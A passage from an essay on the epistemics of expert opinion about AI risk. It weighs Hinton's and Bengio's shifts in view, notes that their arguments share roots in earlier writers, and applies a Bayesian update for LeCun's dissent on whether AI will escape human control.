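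*The New Yorker* described Hinton talking to Bostrom in 2015, when Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, after language models had persuaded him that such AI might be only five to twenty years away. He also had his own reason for concern, which was that identical digital models can share everything each one learns, while brains can't. Bengio changed his mind the same year, after ChatGPT appeared. Both men had known about the warnings for years without making them a priority, and the main change in the meantime was in the technology. This is a good sign that their belief responded to evidence, at least about how soon very capable machines might arrive.

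Hinton and Bengio formed their views on what such machines would do less independently. Hinton relies on instrumental convergence, as Omohundro and Bostrom did before him. Bengio praised Russell's *Human Compatible* when it came out in 2019, and Russell took the book's central problem from Wiener. Their agreement shows that the reasoning can convince experts who never joined the movement, but it isn't an independent discovery of the same danger.

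LeCun had the same expertise and much the same evidence, and he rejects the claim that AI is likely to escape human control. Using the numbers above, the chance that a scientist doesn't assert the claim is 40 per cent if it is true and 80 per cent if it is false. His dissent would therefore halve the odds that the claim is true, lowering the reader's probability from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.
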